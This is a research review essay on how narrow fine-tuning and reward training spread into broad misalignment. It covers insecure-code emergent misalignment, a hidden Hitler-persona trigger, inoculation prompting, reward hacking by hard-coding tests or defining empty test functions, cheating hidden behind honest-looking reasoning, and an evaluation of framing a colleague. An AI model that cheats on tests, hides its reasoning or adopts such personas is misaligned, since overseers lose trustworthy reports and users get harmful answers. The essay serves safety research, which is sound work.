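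The evidence is thin. janus introduces the story as "something like this" and gives no penalty weight or sample counts. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. Most of the essay concerns a different model, text-davinci-002, whose repetitive answers janus first blamed on RLHF. janus later learned that OpenAI had probably trained that model by another method, so reinforcement learning is not the only way to get such behaviour.

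If the anecdote is accurate, the formula explains it fairly well. Ziegler and colleagues had trained GPT-2 on a similar reward with a firm penalty, and the model wrote about police officers who smiled. When the penalty is too weak, probability moves to whatever scores highest, and a crude sentiment model could easily score weddings above every other happy event. The condition the model learned was then roughly "this passage gets a top score from this sentiment model". This differs from what the developers meant by positive, but the model could learn it without believing that people are kinder or that censors are at work.

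The section break looks more like planning, and janus suggests that it may be an early form of power-seeking, since a break frees the model from the earlier text. Reweighting can also explain it. Suppose the starting model would break off and begin a wedding story one time in a million, and that doing so raises the score by one point. At β = 0.05, the likelihood factor is 485 million, which outweighs the low prior. janus predicts that such breaks would be more common where the story has no short, plausible route to a wedding. The same prediction follows from the formula, because a smooth transition would then have a lower prior, so that test could not distinguish a planner from a reweighted predictor.

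Christiano's team tested the model only on prompts from a collection of fiction. Nobody reported how it responded to a newspaper article or a question about strangers, where a change in its picture of the world would have been visible.

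## What models infer from narrow training

Christiano's team tested its wedding model only on fiction. Researchers have since made broader tests a standard method. They train a model on one narrow kind of text, ask it about other things, and use its answers to work out which of several possible lessons it learned. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning on example answers, because this lets researchers control exactly what the model learns from. Fewer experiments use rewards, and their results are less consistent.

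### Insecure code

The best-known case is in Betley and colleagues' 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. The original team fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, and about 65% were when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

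Betley and colleagues used two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. The second is more informative because only the requests differed, so the insecure code alone can't have caused the broad misalignment.

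The persona rule explains the difference by what the code implies about its author. Suppose a helpful assistant leaves a security hole in 2% of its answers and a malicious one in 60%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 30. If the user has asked for a flaw to show to students, the helpful assistant might comply 90% of the time and the malicious one 95%, so each flawed answer multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

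Even the security-course data, used as a control, caused some misalignment in GPT-4.1, mostly when questions resembled the training setting. Dubiński and colleagues trained the model on this data and confirmed that it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they framed the same questions as requests for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same framing. In GPT-4o, the effect nearly vanished, at 0.3%.

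Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes that contradicts the reading "this assistant is malicious". Of these, 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient added deliberately. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. It also gave some bad advice on making quick money in the maritime industry. The harmless recipes narrowed what the model learned to something like "malicious where the sea is involved", which is still much broader than putting poison in fish recipes.

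### Old bird names and a stranger's biography

A model that starts giving bad answers may have adopted a new explanation of its training data or may just have become worse. A second paper by Betley and colleagues, from December 2025, helps distinguish the two. After fine-tuning on outdated names for birds, a model answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. One answer, cited by Marks and colleagues, was that the United States had 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889.

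The training data also fit narrower explanations, such as the assistant being a modern birdwatcher with an old field guide. A modern birdwatcher would have known how many states there are. Damage to the model might explain a wrong number of states, but it doesn't obviously explain a number that was correct in the century when people used those bird names.

In an experiment from the same paper, the researchers wrote 90 answers to personal questions that all match Adolf Hitler's biography, though no single answer identifies him. One, for instance, names Wagner as a favourite composer, as many people would. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, and the researchers mixed them with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without the instruction, the trained GPT-4.1 behaved normally and called itself ChatGPT. Dubiński and colleagues found that with the instruction, the model gave its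 name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

Jermyn's story about the strangers depends on the conjecture that networks combine many weak clues about the same person or world, and the biography data are good evidence that they can. If each answer is three times as likely from Hitler as from an average person, twenty answers multiply the odds that the source is Hitler by about 3.5 billion, while one only triples them. But this evidence comes from supervised examples that the researchers designed to have a single striking explanation.

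Such effects are hard to predict from the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automatically searched for ordinary-looking training data that would produce target behaviors, including a 19th-century persona. Machine learning researchers who read samples of such data predicted the effects only a little better than chance.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

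If a model learns from what an answer implies, developers could change what it learns by changing the request. Two teams tested this in October 2025, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025). The method is to ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leave that instruction out when people use the model.

In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. The model then used Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. In other versions, they kept the same answers but added an instruction to the training prompts. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals, it answered in Spanish without the capitals.

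Tan and colleagues then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, which greatly reduced the misaligned answers in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow habit in the data, such as writing insecure code. One dataset contained nothing harmful, only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these odd tastes also made models misaligned, but training on popular tastes did not. This is hard to explain if the model recognises harm in the data and generalises it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still "perceives" malign intent in the odd tastes.

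The instruction's effect depends on its meaning. One effective version told the model that its code often has a subtle error. A placebo with nearly the same wording, which replaced the part about errors with a remark that users often ask for code, gave no protection. In another test, Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

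Wichers and colleagues studied a case closer to the problem of flawed rewards. They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming solutions that cheat by hard-coding the answer to the one visible test. With two of their four inoculation instructions, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the original model did, although every solution in its training data was a cheat. Presumably it learned how to write and format Python without learning to cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. However, the researchers supplied these examples of reward hacking themselves, and the training did not involve a reward.

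The method is also sensitive to wording. When the aim was to stop a model from agreeing with mistaken users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much worse. Neither the persona rule nor Bayes' rule obviously explains the difference.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the unwanted lesson can remain after inoculation. They repeated the biography experiment with the training instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the training instruction. Some did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite but shares several words. The models had learned when to adopt the character, and the trigger depended partly on the instruction's wording rather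 than its meaning.

### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

None of this explains why a network would learn "be malicious" when "write insecure code" would also fit the data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues have studied this question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found training reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

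A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the strength of a model's bad behaviour is g in every context, plus c · n when it is writing code. Training adjusts g and n, while c is fixed and reflects how strongly the network registers that the task is coding. Training on insecure code pushes the total, g + c · n, from 0 to 1. The usual training method changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so n grows c times as fast as g, and training ends at

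g = 1/(1 + c²), n = c/(1 + c²).

If c is 0.5, then g is 0.8 and n is 0.4, so the model behaves badly at 80% strength even when nobody has mentioned code. The purely narrow solution, with g = 0 and n = 2, fits the training data equally well but lies further from the starting point. Its squared changes sum to 4, compared with 0.8 for the solution that training finds. The narrow solution requires a larger change because n is the weight on a weak signal, whereas g is active all the time.

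The same arithmetic helps explain what happens when developers mix good examples into the training data. Fitting harmless chat data requires g to be zero, so n has to rise to 2, and the model behaves well until it sees code. Dubiński and colleagues observed roughly this in GPT-4o models trained on a mix of ordinary chat and up to 90% insecure code. Under 0.4% of the models' answers to the standard questions were misaligned. For models trained on 90% insecure code, the rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked them to fill in a Python template.

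Inoculation fits too, for much the same reason that Tan and colleagues give. They think an instruction makes the unwanted answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change overall. If the instruction already produces 0.9 of the behaviour, training has to add only 0.1, and g ends at 0.08. With a placebo instruction, which produces none of the behaviour, g ends at 0.8. In line with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to be better at preventing it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five tests. In the fifth, none of the instructions produced the behaviour before training.

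But the toy model treats bad behaviour as a single quantity, so it can't explain why insecure code and praise for Nazis should depend on the same weight. Something in pre-training has to link them. On the persona view, they are linked because people who do one harmful thing on purpose are more likely to do others. The two explanations therefore complement each other, since ease of learning helps explain why a lesson spreads and persona selection helps explain which behaviours spread with it.

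### Forgetting, collapse and disbelief

Three other explanations from 2026 make less use of characters. All of them rest on supervised experiments.

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that fine-tuning overwrites earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, broad misalignment grew as the model fitted the narrow data more closely, whatever the subject. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried let the model learn risky financial advice equally well with clearly less misalignment. They also trained models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some, even though those presumably don't reflect badly on the people who wrote them.

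So part of the effect probably comes from fine-tuning itself, but forgetting doesn't seem to explain all of it. If it did, the fine-tuned model should go back to behaving like the base model. Zhang and colleagues compared how harmless the two models' answers were, question by question, and the correlation averaged about 0.3 on their larger sets of questions. A correlation of that size accounts for under a tenth of the variation. The secure-code control is also hard to explain by forgetting, because those models had the same amount of training on the same requests.

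In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models play 100 people and answer a morality questionnaire ten times as each person, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave an extreme answer, 0 or 5, in 19% of cases before training on insecure code and in 73% after. The characters' answers also became less consistent across repetitions in all four model families tested.

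Training on secure code changed the models in the same direction, but less. It raised GPT-4o's extreme answers to 48% and reduced consistency by an average of 60% across the four families, compared with 75% for insecure code. So much of the damage doesn't require harmful data. GPT-4.1 is an especially clear case. Secure code left it as well aligned as the original, at about 94 out of 100, while insecure code reduced its score to 42. Collapse may accompany emergent misalignment, as Costa and Vicente suggest, but it doesn't explain why a model that confuses its characters would start acting maliciously or as if it were 1880.

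The third explanation concerns what the model believes. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but otherwise harmless answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, at five levels of wrongness. After training on mildly wrong mathematics answers, the model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions. This rose to over 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics answers. The fine-tuned model gave wrong answers to open-ended questions, but in multiple-choice tests it still assigned more probability to the correct answers.

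The team then kept the falsehood the same and varied how the model learned it. For each of 12 recent events, one dataset trained the model to assert a false outcome, and another described a world in which that outcome had happened and had consequences. The model believed the falsehood more firmly after training on the second kind of dataset, and this training caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Matched datasets about the true outcomes caused no rise in misalignment.

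This result is strong, but it competes with the persona view less than it first seems to. A person who repeats a false statement is lying only if they know it is false. The persona view therefore also implies more harm when the model knows the answer is false, and dishonesty was among the traits that grew most inside the models. The experiment adds evidence that what a model learns from an answer depends on what it already knows, as Hubinger and colleagues had argued about conditioning in general, so the same answer could teach one model a fact and another to lie. Disbelief can't be the only cause of broad misalignment, since a preference such as a taste for recorder solos isn't true or false.

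### From examples to rewards

In most of these experiments, someone other than the model wrote the answers, whereas a model trained on a reward learns from its own. If training generalizes more broadly when it uses answers the model was unlikely to give, then training on a reward should generalize less broadly. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reward-trained models forget less is consistent with this.

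Dubiński and colleagues tested part of this. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. One version trained on wrong answers GPT-4.1 had written itself, and the other on wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B. When later asked general questions under the training prompt, the version trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of them, and the version trained on Qwen3-32B's answers to 21.6%. In a similar test, training on its own answers made DeepSeek-V3.1 much less misaligned than training on another model's, but did not clearly do so for Qwen3-32B.

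Reward training also usually reinforces the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and that reasoning may state why the answer is acceptable. In another trivia experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included such reasoning. It was 6.3% when the data kept the empty reasoning markers but not the reasoning itself, so the format alone may account for some of the drop.

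These experiments imitate features of reinforcement learning without using a reward. They suggest that supervised results may overstate how far a rewarded behaviour generalises if the model's reasoning describes the behaviour as harmless. If the reasoning includes "I will cheat here", training could reinforce that reasoning too.

Narrow examples can also corrupt the reward. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reward models on narrow harmful data reversed their preferences in other domains, while a harmless control did not. Two of the corrupted models preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of new pairs, but lost under 5.5 points on a general test of quality. A language model trained on their scores would be rewarded for harm well outside the original domain.

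### Learning to cheat in real training

The most important experiment with rewards is by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. They first told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or through invented documents in its training data. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before the tests ran. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real training tasks, where these tricks earned full reward. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests. The documents alone did not have this effect, so the rewarded cheating seems to have caused it.

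Further training with RLHF removed the misalignment on chat-like questions, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. Similarly, models trained on mixed data with supervised examples behaved well in one context but still behaved badly in another.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried prompts that presented the cheating as acceptable, which reduced broad misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has begun to use this method in training Claude. The result is probably the closest thing to a direct demonstration of Jermyn's point, because changing the framing altered what the model learned even though the tasks and scoring stayed the same.

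The same fix failed in supervised training. The team rewrote the prompts in finished transcripts to permit cheating and fine-tuned a model on them, but misalignment still appeared, especially in agent tasks. Tan and colleagues had found that inoculation works well with supervised examples, at least on standard questions. So results from one kind of training don't reliably predict results from the other, even for the same technique.

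In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the main result with openly available models. They rewarded models for passing the tests on hard programming problems and left three ways to cheat available. As a control, they ran the same training with the cheats disabled. The table shows results for several models that learned to cheat. The average covers several evaluations, including one of whether the model would frame a colleague.

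| Model | Source of knowledge about the tricks | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the misalignment in the table comes from the test about the colleague. Among the models that learned from documents, Olmo 32B was clearly worse than its control, but the comparison for Olmo 7B was less certain because its control had also drifted. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b never learned to cheat from documents alone. When the researchers combined documents and prompts, gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat and became less misaligned. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, they found that the documents alone raised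 misalignment in two of the four models.

For comparison, Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, which raised its average misalignment by about 4 points. In this model, neither supervised examples nor rewarded cheating caused much misalignment beyond the training tasks. The researchers suggest that the models may have memorised the tricks, since there were only three, and never formed a general habit of cheating. They also suggest that open models may associate cheating with immorality less strongly than Claude does. If this second explanation is right, what a model learns from a reward depends on how its pre-training text described the rewarded act, and results from one company's models may not hold for another's.

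Two of their side results are relevant to the role of framing. When training included a KL penalty, models tended to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. Those models showed less broad misalignment than ones whose reasoning mentioned the cheating, though this comparison rests on few runs. Inoculation gave no clear benefit. Olmo 7B learned to cheat under all six framings they tried, and the highest rates on two of the misalignment tests came from runs whose prompts permitted or requested cheating.

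### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

In all the cases so far, a person could guess the meaning of the rewarded behaviour by looking at it. Kim and Choi (2026) removed that possibility in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Their student models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge, usually a copy of the same model told that it loves elephants, scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Rules kept the animals' names out of the lists, and the student received only scores from the judge.

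Each student had a twin that started from the same weights but trained under a judge with a different favourite animal. The researchers measured how much more each student came to favour its own judge's animal than its twin did. They tested 48 combinations of model, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the student could not write enough valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, the students' preferences moved reliably towards their judges'.

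To see how this works, let B be the student's preference for elephants over the other animal. One training step changes it by approximately

ΔB ≈ η · Σ A(x) · k(x),

where the sum runs over the lists x that the student wrote, η is the step size and A(x) is how far the judge's score for a list lies above or below that of the student's other attempts. The last term, k(x), measures how closely making that list more probable is tied, in the student's weights, to a stronger preference for elephants. If the lists the judge favours tend to have a positive k, the preference grows, even though no list is about animals. In the syllable lists, judges favoured letters from their animal's name.

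Kim and Choi confirmed the cause by scoring every list with both judges and training on the average of the two scores. The students still learned the format and changed as much overall, but the transfer of preferences disappeared in both tested combinations.

The transfer of a preference through the scores seems to depend on how the student's and judge's weights happen to match. An explanation based on characters, in which someone who loves elephants might write syllables that sound like "elephant", doesn't fit the details well. Judges told that they hate the animal still passed on a preference for it in three of six combinations, compared with five of six for judges told that they love it. When the judge came from a different model family, no combination produced a reliable transfer, although those judges favoured the same letters. A student that inferred its judge's tastes from the letters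 should have been able to do so with a judge from either family.

The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the twins, and the students' written answers rarely changed detectably. The students were also small, with under two billion weights. When the judges preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers instead of animals, four of twelve combinations moved reliably toward the judge's preference by the end of training and two moved away from it. The resulting choices shifted by at most about one percentage point.

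Even so, the experiment separates knowing the condition for reward from knowing what the model learns, which Jermyn's argument joins. The condition here is completely explicit, since the reward is the probability that a known model assigns to a list. A developer could compute this reward for any text without learning from it that the student was coming to prefer elephants.

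## Can the spread of a trained behaviour be predicted?

In late 2025, OpenAI's chat models began to mention goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures appeared mostly in metaphors, and no routine test flagged them. OpenAI counted the words only because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics.

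The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which users were seeing the word "goblin" in their answers. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that described a playful mentor who never gets too solemn. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

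OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for this personality, intending to encourage playfulness. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with creature words, such as "goblin", higher than answers to the same tasks without them. The developers had been rewarding these words without knowing it.

A flawed reward explains the goblins in Nerdy answers, but training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. Goblins also became more common without the prompt, from a much lower starting point but by nearly the same proportion. If mentions tripled in Nerdy answers, they roughly tripled elsewhere. Training seems to have made the word more likely everywhere by a similar factor.

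OpenAI thinks reusing model outputs made this worse. The reward made playful answers with goblins more common in the text the model wrote during training. Developers then used some of that text as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to mention goblins. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the spread came from this loop and how much happened inside the network during reward training. Anyone forecasting the spread would have needed to know how OpenAI reused model outputs.

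In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. In Codex, its coding product, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid mentioning them.

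### Distance from the default persona

Zhao and colleagues, who cite the goblin case, tried to predict such spread from a measurement taken before training. Under their persona hierarchy model, habits learned close to the default persona spread furthest. To test this, they needed to measure how far a habit spreads and how close a prompt is to the default persona.

For the first, they trained a model under one system prompt and tested it under that prompt and many others. They define

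narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts,

leaving out test prompts that ask for the behaviour. A habit that shows up in 60% of answers under the training prompt and 10% elsewhere has a narrowness of 50 percentage points.

For the second, they ran the model on 10,000 web texts under each system prompt before any fine-tuning. They averaged the network's internal activity at the last input token, which gives one vector μ(s) for each prompt s. The distance from the default is then

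d(s) = 1 − cos( μ(s), μ(default) ),

averaged over a band of middle layers, where "default" means no added system prompt. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a prompt that barely changes the model's state has a distance near zero.

The 120 models covered every combination of two small open models, four behaviours and 15 training prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong sums and cheating on coding tests. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to a homunculus born of alchemy and a string of random characters. The earlier correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 are averages over the four behaviours. Squaring them suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen3-4B and a third in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues say that distance can be used to rank training contexts by how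 well a habit will stay confined to them, but that it gives no calibrated estimate of how far a particular habit will spread.

One of the 15 prompts was the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins with that line as the prompt, the habit had a narrowness of 61.9 points, so it hardly spread, although it did spread in OpenAI's models.

Training history may explain the difference. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit under the default prompt and then taught it again under a different one. The table shows how often goblins appeared in each case, averaged over three different second prompts.

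| Training | Under the second prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt, then second prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under the second prompt alone left other contexts almost free of goblins. In a model that already had the habit of mentioning goblins in its default persona, the same training raised the rate in other contexts by more than 20 points. OpenAI's loop could have worked this way, since it put goblins into general training data while the Nerdy reward was still in use. The comparison is loose, though, because OpenAI's models are much larger and learned the habit from a reward.

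The researchers also reduced the distance from 0.022 to 0.001 by training a model to respond to web texts under the playful-mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt. When the model then learned to cheat under the mentor prompt, the cheating spread completely, and its narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. The narrowness of agreement with wrong sums fell from 26.0 to 5.6, but that of the goblin habit fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. A control that trained one unrelated persona to imitate another left the distance nearly unchanged, yet the narrowness of the wrong-sums habit still fell to 16.9. Distance therefore affects how far a behaviour spreads, but other kinds of extra training can also broaden what a model learns next, and the goblin habit stayed fairly narrow even with almost no distance.

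The difference between narrow and broad habits may lie in which tokens they depend on most. Zhao and colleagues replaced a trained model's internal activity at certain tokens with the untrained model's activity and checked whether the model still showed the habit. Narrow habits depended more on the tokens of the system prompt, while broad ones depended more on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation.

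### A penalty that reaches other prompts

Because an ordinary KL penalty acts only on the training prompts, Zhao and colleagues add a penalty for change under the default prompt, while the model trains under some other prompt s. In the notation used above for reward training, the model maximises

average reward under s − w · average over requests x of KL( π(·|default, x) ‖ π₀(·|default, x) ),

where w sets the strength of the penalty. They call this persona-preserving regularisation.

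The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that was easy to exploit. The grader ran a test function that the model could define, so an empty function earned full marks. The table gives the share of correct solutions and the share of answers in which the model cheated. Every method used the programmer prompt during training except inoculation, which used a prompt that described the loophole and told the model to use it.

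| Method | Correct, programmer prompt | Cheating, programmer prompt | Correct, prompt forbidding cheating | Cheating, prompt forbidding cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.0% | 0% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Reward alone | 45.4% | 49.8% | 44.0% | 53.6% |
| Reward with ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Reward with inoculation | 39.1% | 42.7% | 37.8% | 39.1% |
| Reward with penalty on the default persona | 44.2% | 0.2% | 44.9% | 0% |

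Across four test prompts, the reward alone led to cheating in 42% to 55% of answers, and the new penalty reduced this to at most 0.2%. The ordinary penalty reduced cheating just as well. With the new penalty, though, the model kept most of the skill it gained from training, and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than with the ordinary one. Results varied by about 2 to 4 points between runs, and there were only 150 test problems, so I would want a larger replication before relying on that advantage.

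The cheating also disappeared under the programmer prompt, where the new penalty doesn't apply directly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the penalty makes cheating rarer in all contexts, so training has few instances of it to reinforce. If so, the method would help less against a cheat that the starting model already uses often.

When training supplies examples of the behaviour, the model learns it even with the penalty, which mostly limits where the behaviour appears. Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" with or without the penalty, but the penalty cut the rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut cheating under other prompts from 87.1% to 24.5%, so cheating was still common.

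The idea is also less useful for a general assistant, which developers train largely in its default persona. If s is the default prompt, the new penalty is the same as the ordinary one. And if training is meant to change the default persona, a penalty on changing it is counterproductive.

### A line between two rates

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a formula that predicts the rate of a behaviour outside the training domain. They fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights each, on dangerous medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers about other subjects, such as cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity. In parallel experiments, they trained models to agree with users' bad ideas about law or medicine and tested them on subjects such as finance.

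Rates can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a plot of one rate against another tends to bend near the ends. The probit transform stretches the ends. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the z for which Φ(z) = p. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1 and 16% has a probit of about −1. Mukherjee and colleagues find that

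Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside),

where each pair of domains has its own α and β.

For example, suppose earlier runs gave an intercept of α = −0.5 and a slope of β = 0.6 for medical advice and home repairs. The slope is close to the measured value for this pair, but the intercept is invented. If a new model gives unsafe medical advice 80% of the time, the probit of that rate is 0.84. Multiplying by 0.6 and subtracting 0.5 gives almost zero, so the line predicts unsafe advice on repairs about 50% of the time. For a more lightly trained model with a rate of 20% on medical questions, the probit is −0.84, and the same calculation gives −1.00, which corresponds to a predicted rate of 16% on repairs.

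A simple picture would produce such a line. Suppose a model has some general tendency t towards unsafe advice, and each question has a threshold that t must exceed before the model answers unsafely. If the thresholds in a domain follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the rate of unsafe answers there is Φ((t − m)/s). Solving for t in one domain and substituting it into the formula for the other gives a straight line between the two probits, with

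β = s(inside)/s(outside) and α = ( m(inside) − m(outside) )/s(outside).

On this interpretation, narrow training only raises one shared tendency, and questions in some domains reveal it more readily than questions in others. This fits the persona view well, although other mechanisms could also produce a roughly straight line.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that, when all five models were pooled, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in each of 14 pairs of domains. This figure makes the fit look better than it is, because they varied the learning rate by a factor of a million. Some models had barely changed while others had learned the behaviour thoroughly, and over so wide a range almost any two effects of training will rise together.

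A harder test is to fit the line on four models and predict the fifth. The usual score for this, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's average, and negative for worse ones. The median was 0.94 for agreeing with bad ideas and 0.67 for unsafe advice, and 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice had negative scores. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. Predictions this accurate can distinguish a model that will misbehave half the time from one that will do so 16% of the time, but they can't distinguish one failure in a thousand answers from one in a hundred, and developers of a released model usually care about rates that low.

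The numbers also depend on which judge rates the answers. Mukherjee and colleagues' own judge rated 25.4% of a large set of answers unsafe, but only 4.3% of the same answers were misaligned under the stricter standard from the original work on emergent misalignment. Both standards produced roughly straight lines, but a line fitted to one judge's ratings can't predict the rates another judge would measure.

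To use the line, a developer has to name the behaviour and the outside domain, then train several models to find α and β. The developer can then predict how much a known side effect will grow, but can't use the line to discover that rewarding a nerdy style will make a model mention goblins, because nobody would think to fit a line for that. The models in these experiments were all trained with supervised learning, as were the 120 models behind Zhao and colleagues' correlations, so we don't know whether either relation holds for reward training on the largest models.

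Other studies have found warning signs that are available before training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how strongly a model believed the wrong answers it was about to learn. In all four subjects they tested, the less the model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became. The correlations were above 0.8, but each was based on only a handful of levels of wrongness. For single false facts they found a correlation of 0.96, but they measured belief after training, so this result is more an explanation than a forecast. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found that models trained to give wrong trivia answers became more misaligned under the training prompt when they had initially assigned those answers a lower probability. Both results suggest that developers should look most closely at training text that the model initially disbelieves or rates as improbable.

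### Training only the later layers

The usual ways of restraining fine-tuning include training for less time, penalising large weights and restricting updates to a small set of adjustable numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that these measures move a model along the line without changing the line. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the weight penalty and the restricted updates changed the slope by at most 0.13. The measures can reduce unsafe advice on home repairs only by reducing unsafe advice on medicine too, so they don't help when the developer wants to keep the in-domain behaviour.

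The choice of which layers to update made more difference. These models process text through a stack of 28 to 64 layers. The slope between medical advice and home repairs was 0.63 when the researchers updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Updating the last three gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice. The questions and their thresholds have not changed, so in the threshold picture a lower slope means that the tendency outside the training domain no longer rises in step with the tendency inside it.

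A lower slope doesn't guarantee less harm, because the intercept can change as well. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore paired runs whose rates of unsafe advice inside the training domain differed by at most two percentage points. Training the last layers gave a lower rate outside the domain in 63% of the 1,450 comparisons, with a median difference of about 2 points. In 376 of these comparisons, both models gave unsafe advice in the training domain at least half the time. Within that group, training the last layers gave a lower rate outside the domain in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points. The method therefore helps mainly when the model has learned the behaviour well. Three quarters of the paired runs came from one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

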